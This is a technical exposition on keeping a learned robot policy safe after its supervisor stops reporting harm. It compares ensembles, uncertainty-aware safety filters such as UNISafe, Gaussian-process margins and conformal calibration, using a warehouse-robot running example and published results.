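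Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried this with their simulated plant-watering robot. The robot moves on a ten-by-ten grid and earns +1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one, but it sees these rewards only in the left half of the grid. When both halves contained the same kind of plant, a reward model trained on the left half worked almost as well on the right. The researchers then added cacti to the right half, where watering one carried a penalty of −1 that the robot never observed. The robot watered the cacti about as often as ordinary plants, even though its input encoded them differently.

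The cautious version uses 500 reward models, all trained on the same monitored data but from different random starting settings. Their predictions therefore tend to be similar for familiar plants and can differ for new ones. The agent learns by k-of-N optimization. It repeatedly draws N models at random, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and improves the policy's average reward across those k.

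Suppose 70% of the models predict +1 for watering an unfamiliar plant and 30% predict −1. The average over all models is +0.4, so an agent that uses the average waters it. With k = 5 and N = 10, a typical draw contains three models that predict −1 and seven that predict +1. The worst five predictions are three of −1 and two of +1, which average −0.2, so the agent leaves the plant alone. The agent that uses the average stops watering once more than half of the models predict −1. Over many draws, a 5-of-10 agent stops at about 25%, and a 1-of-10 agent at about 7%. Below that share, even the 1-of-10 agent waters the plant, because most draws of ten contain no model that predicts −1.

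Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested these policies in a "botanical garden". The monitored half now held both ordinary plants and cacti, and the other half also held new plants with one of five codes. With a single reward model, the agent watered one of the new plants about 4.0 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for the ordinary plants in the monitored half. That new plant's code was the exact opposite of the cactus code, which may have made it look especially good to water. Both cautious policies watered it only about 0.8 times per episode, and watered the ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than the single-model agent did.

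The fivefold reduction comes from that one plant. The single model watered each of the other four new plants at most 0.1 times per episode and never watered two of them. The 4.0 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.0. More importantly, the robot in the garden had already learned from the cacti that it should not water everything. In the earlier test it had no such example, and 500 models trained on that data might all have agreed on watering the cacti.

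### When all the models are wrong together

Agreement among models is weak evidence when they share the same data or design. In the two-action example from the *SPiDR* paper, all the simulators are identical, but because the outcome is random, the variance is still 0.24 for the riskier action and 0.25 for the safer one. A penalty based on this variance makes the agent more careful overall, much as a tighter limit would, but the penalty is slightly larger for the safer action, which is the one the agent should take.

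Disagreement between models can also reveal errors that none of them represents. In the simulated race-car task, the training simulators left out the forces between tyre and ground. The test simulator included them, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the limit. A likely reason is that different errors matter in the same unstable states, so disagreement caused by friction can also warn of an error in tyre forces. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, As and colleagues found that the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a small disturbance can change the outcome.

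This argument is much weaker for harm. A true limit of 0.7 m does not make the models' predictions unstable at 0.7 m. If the supervisor's labels never included top-heavy loads, hundreds of networks trained on them may all predict a limit of 0.5 m. An agent that searches for the best action tends to find the cases where they all underestimate the harm. An engineer can create disagreement by building models with limits of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 m, all of which fit the labels. The robot would then keep its distance, but its caution would come from the engineer's choice of limits, not from anything in the data. Disagreement can also indicate that a situation is unfamiliar, which is how the robot safety filter UNISafe uses it.

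### Too much caution

Raising the cost estimate everywhere can make an agent useless and even stop it from learning. A learning agent adjusts its actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. If a critic raises the cost of every untried action, the predicted costs flatten out and the agent can no longer tell which direction is safer. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Safe But Not Sorry*, using a simulated task where a car has to avoid 20 hazards. The mean squared error in the slope of the predicted cost was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic, 1.95 for a conservative one, and 0.10 for their own Uncertain Safety Critic.

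Bethell and colleagues' critic raises its cost estimates mainly where they are uncertain. They measure uncertainty by how strongly a single example would shift the network's parameters, and double its weight where the predicted cost is above average. Where data is sparse, they also train the critic on costs interpolated from the nearest recorded examples. This lowers the measured uncertainty without adding any evidence about harm. Later cost observations can correct a bad interpolation, but the warehouse robot receives none after its supervisor leaves, so the error would remain.

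Bethell and colleagues report that their method reduces safety violations by up to 40%. The shorter conference version, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), *Safe But Not Sorry*, makes clear that this is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism. The 40% figure comes from a task in which a car has to press the correct button among hazards. The average cost during training was 9.5 for the agent with no safety mechanism, 6.0 for their method and 5.6 for the conservative critic, all above the limit of 5.

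In ten deployment runs, the new method always pressed the right button, while the conservative critic succeeded in 70% of runs. But the new method had an average cost of 15.9, compared with 7.9, and it exceeded the cost limit in deployment in four of the six tasks. Throughout training, the agents observed their costs and used them to adjust the penalty after every episode. The experiments therefore support concentrating caution where the critic is uncertain, but they don't show that the resulting policy stays within its limit once nobody reports the costs.

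### Learning from recorded costs alone

Offline safe reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded runs, is closer to the warehouse robot's situation. Many researchers compare such methods on DSRL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots and vehicles. They divide each policy's cost by the limit, so a value above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit. The benchmark is easier than the warehouse because the recorded data include a cost for every step and policies are tested in the same simulation that produced the data.

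Even so, treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous has had mixed results. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) compared nine methods on eight tasks with a strict cost limit of 5. One of them, CPQ, treats actions outside the data as inherently risky. It exceeded the limit on three tasks, and on two of those it incurred more than twice the allowed cost. On three others it met the limit but earned almost no reward. Chemingui and colleagues' own method, O3SRL, was the only one to meet the limit on all eight tasks. It uses a standard offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and during training it repeatedly chooses the weight on cost from five fixed values.

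Another approach gives the agent a running budget. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) learn the lowest future cost any policy could achieve after each action, then allow only actions for which this cost fits the remaining budget. In environments with random outcomes, they carry the slack forward. Suppose the budget is 10 and the chosen action's lowest expected cost is 6, leaving a slack of 4. If the agent then happens to reach a state where the lowest expected cost is 8, its new budget is 8 + 4 = 12 (leaving discounting aside). The expected total still stays within the original limit, because smaller budgets after good luck offset larger ones after bad luck.

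This update uses learned costs and the observed next state, but no observed costs. It avoids a weakness in the proof by Su and colleagues, which relied on subtracting the actual cost of each step. The budget is still only as accurate as the costs the agent learned beforehand. Across the three groups that make up the 38 DSRL tasks, the average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar used learned costs for the first two groups and subtracted actual costs in the third, where the environment is deterministic.

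The most recent of these methods checks each action before the agent takes it. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) starts with all the states that are safe now and repeatedly removes those from which the data give too little evidence of a safe next step. Two networks then estimate whether a proposed action leads to one of the remaining states, and the agent uses the lower score, a pessimistic estimate from an ensemble of two. If that score is too low, a fallback rule picks another action. In Wang and Zhang's tests, the method met the average cost limit on all 17 tasks and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared.

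## Keeping more distance in unfamiliar situations

A pessimistic cost estimate assigns higher costs to uncertain actions, but a robot with enough budget left can still take them. A stricter option is to widen the safety margin in situations where the robot has fewer labels. Where it has none, the margin can keep the robot out entirely.

Suppose the supervisor checked 500 passes in the main aisle and none in a new annex. With a varying margin, the robot can drive close to the racks in the main aisle and stay well away from those in the annex. This requires only a measure of how unfamiliar each situation is, not reports of harm.

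### Confidence bounds from Gaussian processes

An early form of this idea uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown quantity at a point x from measurements at other points. It gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and grows away from them. If the quantity measures harm, the agent treats x as safe only when

μ(x) + β · σ(x) ≤ limit

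where β sets how many standard deviations of margin it keeps. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses the mirror image of this rule for a quantity that must stay high, such as a controller's performance. It starts from settings known to be safe, tries only settings whose lower bound is acceptable, and adds each result to its data. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes the first use on a real robot, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several constraints at once.

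In the warehouse, a Gaussian process could predict how the distance at which damage begins depends on the height of the stacked cartons. Suppose the engineer initially expects 0.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The supervisor then checks many runs past stacks 1.5 m high, which confirm 0.5 m, and none past other heights. For a stack that differs in height by h, a common choice of Gaussian process gives

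σ = 0.2 m · √(1 − exp(−h² / L²))

The length scale L describes how quickly the damage distance can change with height. If L is 0.5 m, σ is 0.04 m for a 1.6 m stack and 0.16 m for a 2 m stack. With β = 2, the robot stays 0.58 m from the shorter stack and 0.82 m from the taller one.

The formula uses the heights the supervisor checked but not what the supervisor found there, so the robot can compute a margin for a stack it has never encountered. For the same reason, the margin depends heavily on L. If the engineer had set L to 2 m instead of 0.5 m, the robot would pass the 2 m stack at only 0.60 m, and the engineer can't tell from labels at a single height which choice is right.

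The length scale is part of the process's kernel, the function that describes how similar two points are assumed to be. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), SafeOpt violated its safety requirement when run with a wrong kernel setting. The paper's own method kept violations below the target rate despite the wrong setting, but it did this by adjusting to safety measurements as they arrived.

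Even with the right kernel, β can be too small. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out that practical versions of SafeOpt simply set β to a value such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the theoretical guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with β = 2, and it tried unsafe settings in 2,862 runs, compared with none when β was valid.

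A valid β includes an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how strongly the function varies relative to the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues knew the norm because they had built the function themselves, but they see no clear way to derive such a bound in practice. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that an invalid bound again leads to significant violations. Fiedler and colleagues propose instead assuming a limit on how fast the function can change. In the warehouse, we might assume that the damage distance grows by at most 20 cm per metre of stack height. A warehouse engineer can at least judge whether this assumption is reasonable.

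### Filters that look ahead

A safety filter checks each action the robot proposes and either lets it through or replaces it with one from a cautious fallback policy. If the filter checks only the current distance, it may intervene too late. Many filters therefore use a reachability value, which measures how close the robot will come to failure despite its best efforts:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

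Here ℓ(s) is the robot's current distance from failure, which is negative once the robot has failed, and s′ is the state that follows action a. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight at a rack and needs 0.3 m to stop. At 0.7 m from the rack, it is 0.2 m outside the learned boundary of 0.5 m, so ℓ is 0.2. But even with full braking it would stop at 0.4 m, 0.1 m inside the boundary, so V is −0.1. At 0.9 m, V is 0.1. A filter that intervenes when V falls to 0.05 would start braking at 0.85 m.

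*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes such values from camera images, with a filter called LatentSafe. It uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how each action changes it. A classifier trained on labelled failures supplies ℓ. The engineer can train V and the fallback policy inside the world model, without causing real accidents.

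The world model may be wrong about situations it has not seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that never entered a certain failure zone during training. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat entering the zone as safe.

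### How UNISafe works

Seo and colleagues developed UNISafe to correct this. Its world model and failure classifier learn from recorded runs with failure labels, as in LatentSafe. UNISafe adds an ensemble of five or ten smaller networks, each of which predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution. Their disagreement u is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

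where H is an entropy, a measure of spread. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms cancel and u is zero, because the spread reflects noise that they agree on. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, the average distribution is much wider than any single one, and u is large.

The next step is to choose a threshold ε above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal calibration on recorded runs they had kept out of training. They then redefine the distance from failure as

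new ℓ = min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. When u exceeds ε, the second term is negative, so an unfamiliar transition counts as a failure whatever the classifier predicts. Training V on the new ℓ yields a fallback policy that steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as from known failures, and a filter that can intervene before the robot reaches either.

During use, the fallback policy takes over if the proposed action would lead to an unfamiliar transition or if V is too low. If the fallback action would also lead to an unfamiliar transition, the robot should stop and ask for help. In a test with a real robot arm, changing the target block's colour did not trigger a stop, but larger changes to the scene did.

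Seo and colleagues also tested whether it would be enough to penalize unfamiliar situations instead of forbidding them. They trained an agent on recorded data and subtracted 0.5 · u from its reward at every step. It failed in 63% of runs on a task with toy blocks and in 95% of runs on a harder version. With UNISafe filtering its actions, the same agent failed in 26% and 36%. This supports forbidding unfamiliar situations, although they report only one penalty weight, and a heavier penalty might have done better.

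### What the threshold guarantees

A detector can raise a false alarm by treating a safe case as harmful, or miss a harmful case by treating it as safe. UNISafe's threshold guarantees a limit only on false alarms. Seo and colleagues calibrate it on familiar transitions because they have no examples of unfamiliar ones. In most of their tests, a new run under familiar conditions is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold in at least 95% of its steps. An ensemble whose members never disagreed about dangerous cases could meet the same guarantee while missing all of them.

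One test of the threshold used a simulated car whose true set of safe states could be computed. The 1,000 training runs never entered the failure zone. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the figure for unsafe states to 43% and increased the figure for safe ones to 98%.

The guarantee still holds at the higher threshold, because raising a threshold can only reduce the number of alarms. It can therefore hold even when the filter misses more than half of the unsafe states. The calibrated threshold did well in this test, but an operator without harm feedback could not confirm that it does equally well elsewhere, because the alarm rate could be low either because the robot was safe or because the filter was missing the danger.

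With the threshold lowered by 0.3, the filter recognized 96% of unsafe states and 85% of safe ones. In this test, setting the threshold 0.3 too low reduced the share of safe states recognized by 8 percentage points, while setting it 0.3 too high reduced the share of unsafe states recognized by 52 points. If other systems behave similarly, an operator who receives no reports of harm should choose a threshold below the calibrated one.

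### Results with blocks

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 3,000 runs, some of which ended in failure, and tested them from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| CQL (conservative critic, recorded data) | 63% | 33% | 4% |
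| COMBO (conservative critic, recorded and predicted data) | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. The simpler measure, which does not separate noise from lack of knowledge, led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. The two conservative critics, which do not measure uncertainty, did worse than LatentSafe. COMBO intervened in 55% of steps and still had the same failure rate as using no filter.

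A filter that ignores uncertainty can lead to more failures than using no filter. When a different policy proposed the actions, the arm failed in 44% of runs without a filter, 51% with LatentSafe, which ignores uncertainty, and 15% with UNISafe. UNISafe also left 28% of runs unfinished.

The real robot arm played Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed, but with a filter switched on. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe was set to intervene at a higher safety value (0.2 instead of 0.05). The difference is too large to be chance. Because all the recorded runs had failed, the replays don't show how often UNISafe would interrupt a good player. The recorded actions also couldn't adapt to the filter's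 corrections the way a person would.

UNISafe helps most when the training data contain few failures. In another test, the simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. Seo and colleagues used 1,000 expert runs that never came too close to it and added varying numbers of random runs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the recognition rates for safe and unsafe states. With no random runs, LatentSafe scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and UNISafe scored 0.84. With 50 random runs, the scores were 0.84 and 0.93, and with 500, both filters reached 0.97. The warehouse robot's supervisor labelled only some of the situations it will meet, so the robot is closer to the cases in which UNISafe scored higher.

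### Wrong in familiar situations

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system. They also note that the world model can be wrong in situations that count as familiar. UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests what happens when that last assumption fails. Cao and Bansal trained a car's world model on normal ground, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks in UNISafe's ensemble had all learned from normal ground, so they made the same wrong prediction on the patch. They disagreed no more there than elsewhere, and UNISafe's score stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the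 one inferred from the next image, and make the filter more cautious when the two differ. This method needs no reports of harm, but it reacts only after the model has made an error.

When Cao and Bansal changed the time step or delayed the camera images in their simulated robot-arm task, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but it repeatedly classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and often stalled. On a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin, UNISafe prevented many failures when they jerked the tomato out of its dustpan, because it detected the jerk as unfamiliar. With delayed images, however, Cao and Bansal's method rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters.

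Small errors can also add up unnoticed. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the type of world model that UNISafe uses on four simulated control tasks. They had it predict 50 steps ahead without new images and compared the predictions with the true motion. Even from familiar starting states, the error grew steadily while the ensemble's disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement started high but soon fell to the familiar level, although the predictions kept getting worse. Some of that fall is expected, because they had chosen these starting states for their high disagreement. The predictions also tended to drift back towards situations common in the training data.

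UNISafe partly protects against this because it checks every predicted step. If disagreement exceeds the threshold once, V stays low for the states that lead there, even if later steps look familiar. But if a prediction goes wrong gradually and disagreement stays below the threshold at each step, a dangerous plan can still look safe.

Some filters come with a proof of safety, but the proof has to assume that this problem does not occur. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter that looks for a short plan that satisfies the safety constraints and stays where the filter's ensemble is certain. The proof assumes that the model's average prediction is essentially correct wherever the ensemble is certain. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone, UPSi caused fewer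 violations than an earlier filter that did not require certainty, but the tests used simplifications that break the formal guarantee.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A more basic objection is that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to measure. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should detect the model's errors, and that good scores at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for error, because a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

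Many detectors do not measure unfamiliarity well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. They tested 14 image models with common confidence scores. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. These figures are for image classifiers, so we can't infer UNISafe's miss rate from them. But Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulate, because the models that fit the data become more alike. The models in an ensemble trained on a million passes by ordinary cartons might therefore make similar predictions about a tall stack, even if their training data included none.

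The opposite error occurred in the test with the round obstacle. The car was safe once it drove off the edge of the map, but the training data did not cover that area. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the unfamiliarity penalty there, so that the filter would not treat a successful escape as a failure. Engineers can do this only where they already know that the unfamiliar area is safe.

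New tape on the warehouse floor may be unfamiliar to the robot but harmless, while a top-heavy load in an ordinary closed carton looks familiar but is dangerous. UNISafe's ensemble would not help with such a load because its networks, like SPiDR's simulators, differ only in how they predict the scene will change, and a single classifier judges whether the result is harmful. To estimate how often that classifier is wrong, the operator needs labelled examples of harm, which the supervisor has to collect before leaving.

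## Calibrating the threshold on labelled data from before deployment

An operator can also use labelled examples of harm to set the margin directly. Suppose the supervisor spends the last weeks at 199 racks that the robot did not train on. At each rack, the robot drives past closer and closer until a glass cracks, and the supervisor records how much farther from the rack the damage began than the robot had estimated. The operator then picks a margin that would have been wide enough at nearly all of these racks. This method, called conformal calibration, needs no model of the errors.

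The other approaches all depend on something the operator can't check without reports of harm, such as an assumed bell curve, SPiDR's penalty weight or the length scale of a Gaussian process. Calibration instead uses measured errors and a violation rate that the operator chooses. It also captures errors that every model in an ensemble shares, because the supervisor finds the cracked glass even when all the models miss it. A poor model widens the margin but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

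In the earlier warehouse, 16% of the racks carry top-heavy loads, and damage there begins 0.23 m further out than the robot estimates. If the operator accepts a violation rate of 5%, the Gaussian margin is 0.16 m, and the robot does damage at every top-heavy rack. Cantelli's inequality gives a safe margin of 0.44 m. About 32 of the supervisor's 199 racks would be top-heavy, and calibration would set the margin at their error, 0.23 m. That is enough for every rack and about half the margin that Cantelli's inequality gives.

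### Ranking the errors

The rule follows from a short argument about ranks. Sort the 199 measured errors together with the unknown error at the next rack. If all 200 are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. The probability that it is among the 190 smallest is therefore 190/200, or 95%. In that case it is no larger than the 190th smallest of the measured errors, so the operator uses that error as the margin. For n measured errors and a risk tolerance α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, with

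k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

P(new error ≤ k-th smallest) ≥ k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The argument uses only the order of the errors, so their distribution doesn't matter. With α = 0.05, the operator needs at least 19 racks. With ten racks, k would be 11, but there would be only ten errors.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, trace this method to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators that began in the late 1990s. They extend it from the chance of an error to the average size of a loss. Let Lᵢ(m) be the loss in case i at margin m, for example the share of glasses broken, and let B be the largest possible loss. The operator chooses the smallest margin for which

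(L₁(m) + … + Lₙ(m) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

B stands in for the loss on the next case, which nobody knows yet. Suppose someone did know it and chose the smallest margin at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Each case is equally likely to be the new one, so the new case's expected loss at that margin is at most α. The operator assumes the new case has the worst possible loss, B, and so chooses a margin at least as wide. If a wider margin never increases the loss, the operator's expected loss is also at most α.

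When the loss is 1 for damage and 0 for no damage, the rule becomes (violations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. With 199 cases and α = 0.05, at most nine violations may remain at the chosen margin. With α = 0.001, the operator needs at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999, no violations may remain. If no margin qualifies, the rule returns the most cautious setting available, which for the robot may mean staying parked.

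Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They used 1,000 labelled images to choose how large the model's outlines should be, aiming to miss 10% of the polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate on the remaining 781 images was 9.87%.

The guarantee assumes that a wider margin never increases the loss, but this can fail. In an aisle with racks on both sides, a robot that keeps further from the left rack gets closer to the right one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the operator chose. One remedy is to replace each case's loss at a given margin with its worst loss at that margin or any wider one. This restores the guarantee but can be very cautious. Applying the same correction to the average loss is less cautious, but the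 version that *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares leaves out the extra B that protects against small samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the essential requirement is stability, meaning that the chosen setting barely depends on any single case. Losses that never increase as the margin widens meet this requirement automatically.

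### An average over warehouses that might have been

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the 5% is an average over both the new case and the random draw of the calibration data. The target is therefore met only on average across operators. Some will happen to calibrate on unusually forgiving racks and get a margin that is too thin, and others will get one that is too wide.

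Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that a hospital calibrates its system once and then uses it on many patients. They calibrated a classifier of tissue images to produce a list of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. With only ten calibration images, the lists contained the right label more than 90% of the time on average across many calibration sets, but less than 85% of the time for 19% of the sets. With 200 images, such shortfalls disappeared.

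The warehouse operator also calibrates only once, and can't find out later whether the draw was lucky. Kladny and colleagues describe a less well-known guarantee that applies to a single calibration set. If v of the n calibration errors exceed the margin, then

P(actual violation rate > p) ≤ P(a binomial count with n trials and probability p is at most v)

With 199 racks, p = 0.05 and the standard choice of v = 9, the right-hand side is 46%, so the operator has little more than an even chance of staying within 5%. If the operator instead uses the 195th smallest error, only five places higher in the ranking, v is 4 and the probability of exceeding 5% drops to 2.7%. This is the better rule for an operator without harm feedback. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes another guarantee for a single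 calibrated model, which approaches the standard one as the calibration set grows.

None of these guarantees covers each situation separately. If top-heavy loads made up 4% of the runs, the robot could break glass on every one and still meet a 5% tolerance. The operator can calibrate separately for each type of load, but at that tolerance this requires at least 19 cases of each type, and many more for a reliable result. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe the same problem in aircraft design, where engineers want an error estimate for each region of the aircraft but have little data for some regions.

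### Deciding how far a new policy may go

The supervisor had to break glass at every rack to find the distance at which damage begins. Ordinary records show only whether a run did damage at the distance the robot drove, not what would have happened at another distance. The operator therefore can't use them to calculate the loss at each possible margin.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) avoids this problem by adjusting how often the robot takes each action. The method starts with labelled runs of a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and a new policy π, which was trained for reward and whose risk is unknown. Both policies choose their actions at random with known probabilities. The likelihood ratio π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) is how many times as often π takes action a in situation x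 as π₀ does.

The method puts a ceiling β on this ratio:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min{ π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) }

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new policy.

Suppose the warehouse robot can pass a rack at a distance of 1.0, 0.7 or 0.6 m, and the supervisor has labelled 1,000 runs of the safe policy. None of the 700 runs at 1.0 m did damage, but 4 of the 200 at 0.7 m and 10 of the 100 at 0.6 m did. The operator accepts a damage rate of 5%.

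| Policy | 1.0 m | 0.7 m | 0.6 m | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.5% |
| β = 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 3.7% |
| β = 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 5.2% |
| New policy | 10% | 20% | 70% | 8.0% |

The method estimates the risk of a policy that has never run by reweighting the labelled runs from the safe policy. With β = 2, the robot passes at 0.6 m four times as often as under the safe policy, so each run at that distance counts four times. Each run at 0.7 m counts twice, and each run at 1.0 m counts as 2/7 of a run. The weights again sum to 1,000, and the 10 damaging runs at 0.6 m and 4 at 0.7 m contribute 10 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 48. The method then adds the next run, gives it the largest possible weight, 4, and counts it as damaging. The estimated risk is 52/1,004, or 5.2%.

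The search starts with the smallest β and moves up until the estimate first exceeds α. It doesn't try bolder settings beyond that point, even if some would look safe, because picking the boldest setting that looks safe would favour settings whose risk the data happen to underestimate. In the example, the search stops just below β = 1.85, where the robot makes 38% of its passes at 0.6 m, compared with 70% under the new policy. To get this lower rate, the robot draws a distance from the new policy, always accepts 1.0 or 0.7 m, and accepts 0.6 m with a probability of about 26%. If it rejects the distance, it draws again.

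Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures stability. It is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. If such a swap changes β by 2% on average, then with α = 0.05 and B = 1 the expected loss can be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%. The operator should therefore aim somewhat below the rate that is really acceptable. The proof also needs the policy to change smoothly with β, which the ceiling ensures. The loss itself need not be smooth, which is useful because nobody knows how it behaves. After several rounds of new policies, the exact weights become too expensive to compute. Prinster and colleagues then approximate them, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their multi-round experiments.

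The method can't allow any action that the safe policy never takes. If the safe policy always stays a metre from the rack, then β · π₀ is zero at 0.7 m for any β, and so is the robot's probability of driving there. For the robot to be allowed closer, somebody has to accept a few close passes, and perhaps some broken glass, while the supervisor can still label them.

### Tests of the method

One of the three main experiments used only labels from before deployment. It tested a different part of the work, a generalized form of conformal risk control that also searches from the most cautious setting to the least, but adjusts a threshold instead of a policy. Prinster and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to several thousand medical questions. Another language model had split each answer into separate claims, and the method removed those below a confidence threshold. The loss was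 the share of the remaining claims that were false.

A stricter threshold can increase this loss. Suppose an answer contains a false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and two true ones with 0.8 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 keeps all three, so a third of them are false, while a threshold of 0.85 keeps only the false one. Prinster and colleagues calibrated on 70% of the questions and tested on the rest, over 25 random splits. The share of false claims stayed at or below the target for all 20 targets they tried, from 0.5% to 10%. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives that were more cautious. The test questions came from the same collection as the calibration questions, so exchangeability is a safe assumption. A language model labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, so the guarantee applies to that model's labels, which may be medically wrong.

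The experiments on policy control used fresh feedback in every round. In one, a learner chose which records to add to its training data from three data sets, on robot-arm movement, aerofoil noise and medical spending. It favoured records with uncertain predictions, many of which Prinster and colleagues had marked as infeasible. The learner started with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and received feedback after each choice on whether the record was feasible. With α = 0.2, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target. In some cases the learner's predictions were also more accurate than without control.

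In the other experiment, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that resembles protein design. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80% over 20 rounds of training for better scores. With control, the operator could set this share through α. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But a tolerance that high makes sense only when a violation just wastes one attempt, and it would be unacceptable if each violation meant broken glass.

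An operator without harm feedback can still use policy control once, because the first calibration needs only labelled runs of the safe policy. Its guarantee applies to the first deployment. The operator then has to keep β fixed, because each further step in these experiments relied on new labels. Adaptive conformal inference also needs new labels, because it moves the threshold after each observed error.

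### Learning unsafe regions from a few stopped flights

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) calibrate a warning system for robots, using only a few dozen failures in most tests. A person watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The system stores the state where each of these runs stopped. During later use, it compares the current state's distance to the nearest stored unsafe state with its distance to the nearest safe one, and raises an alert if the resulting score is below a threshold.

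To set the threshold, Feldman and colleagues compute the same score for each stored unsafe state, using its nearest neighbour among the other unsafe states, and rank the scores as before. With 25 unsafe states and a tolerated miss rate of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest score. Because they use all 25 states for both learning and calibration, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. Holding back ten of the states for calibration would have raised it to 1/11, or 9.1%.

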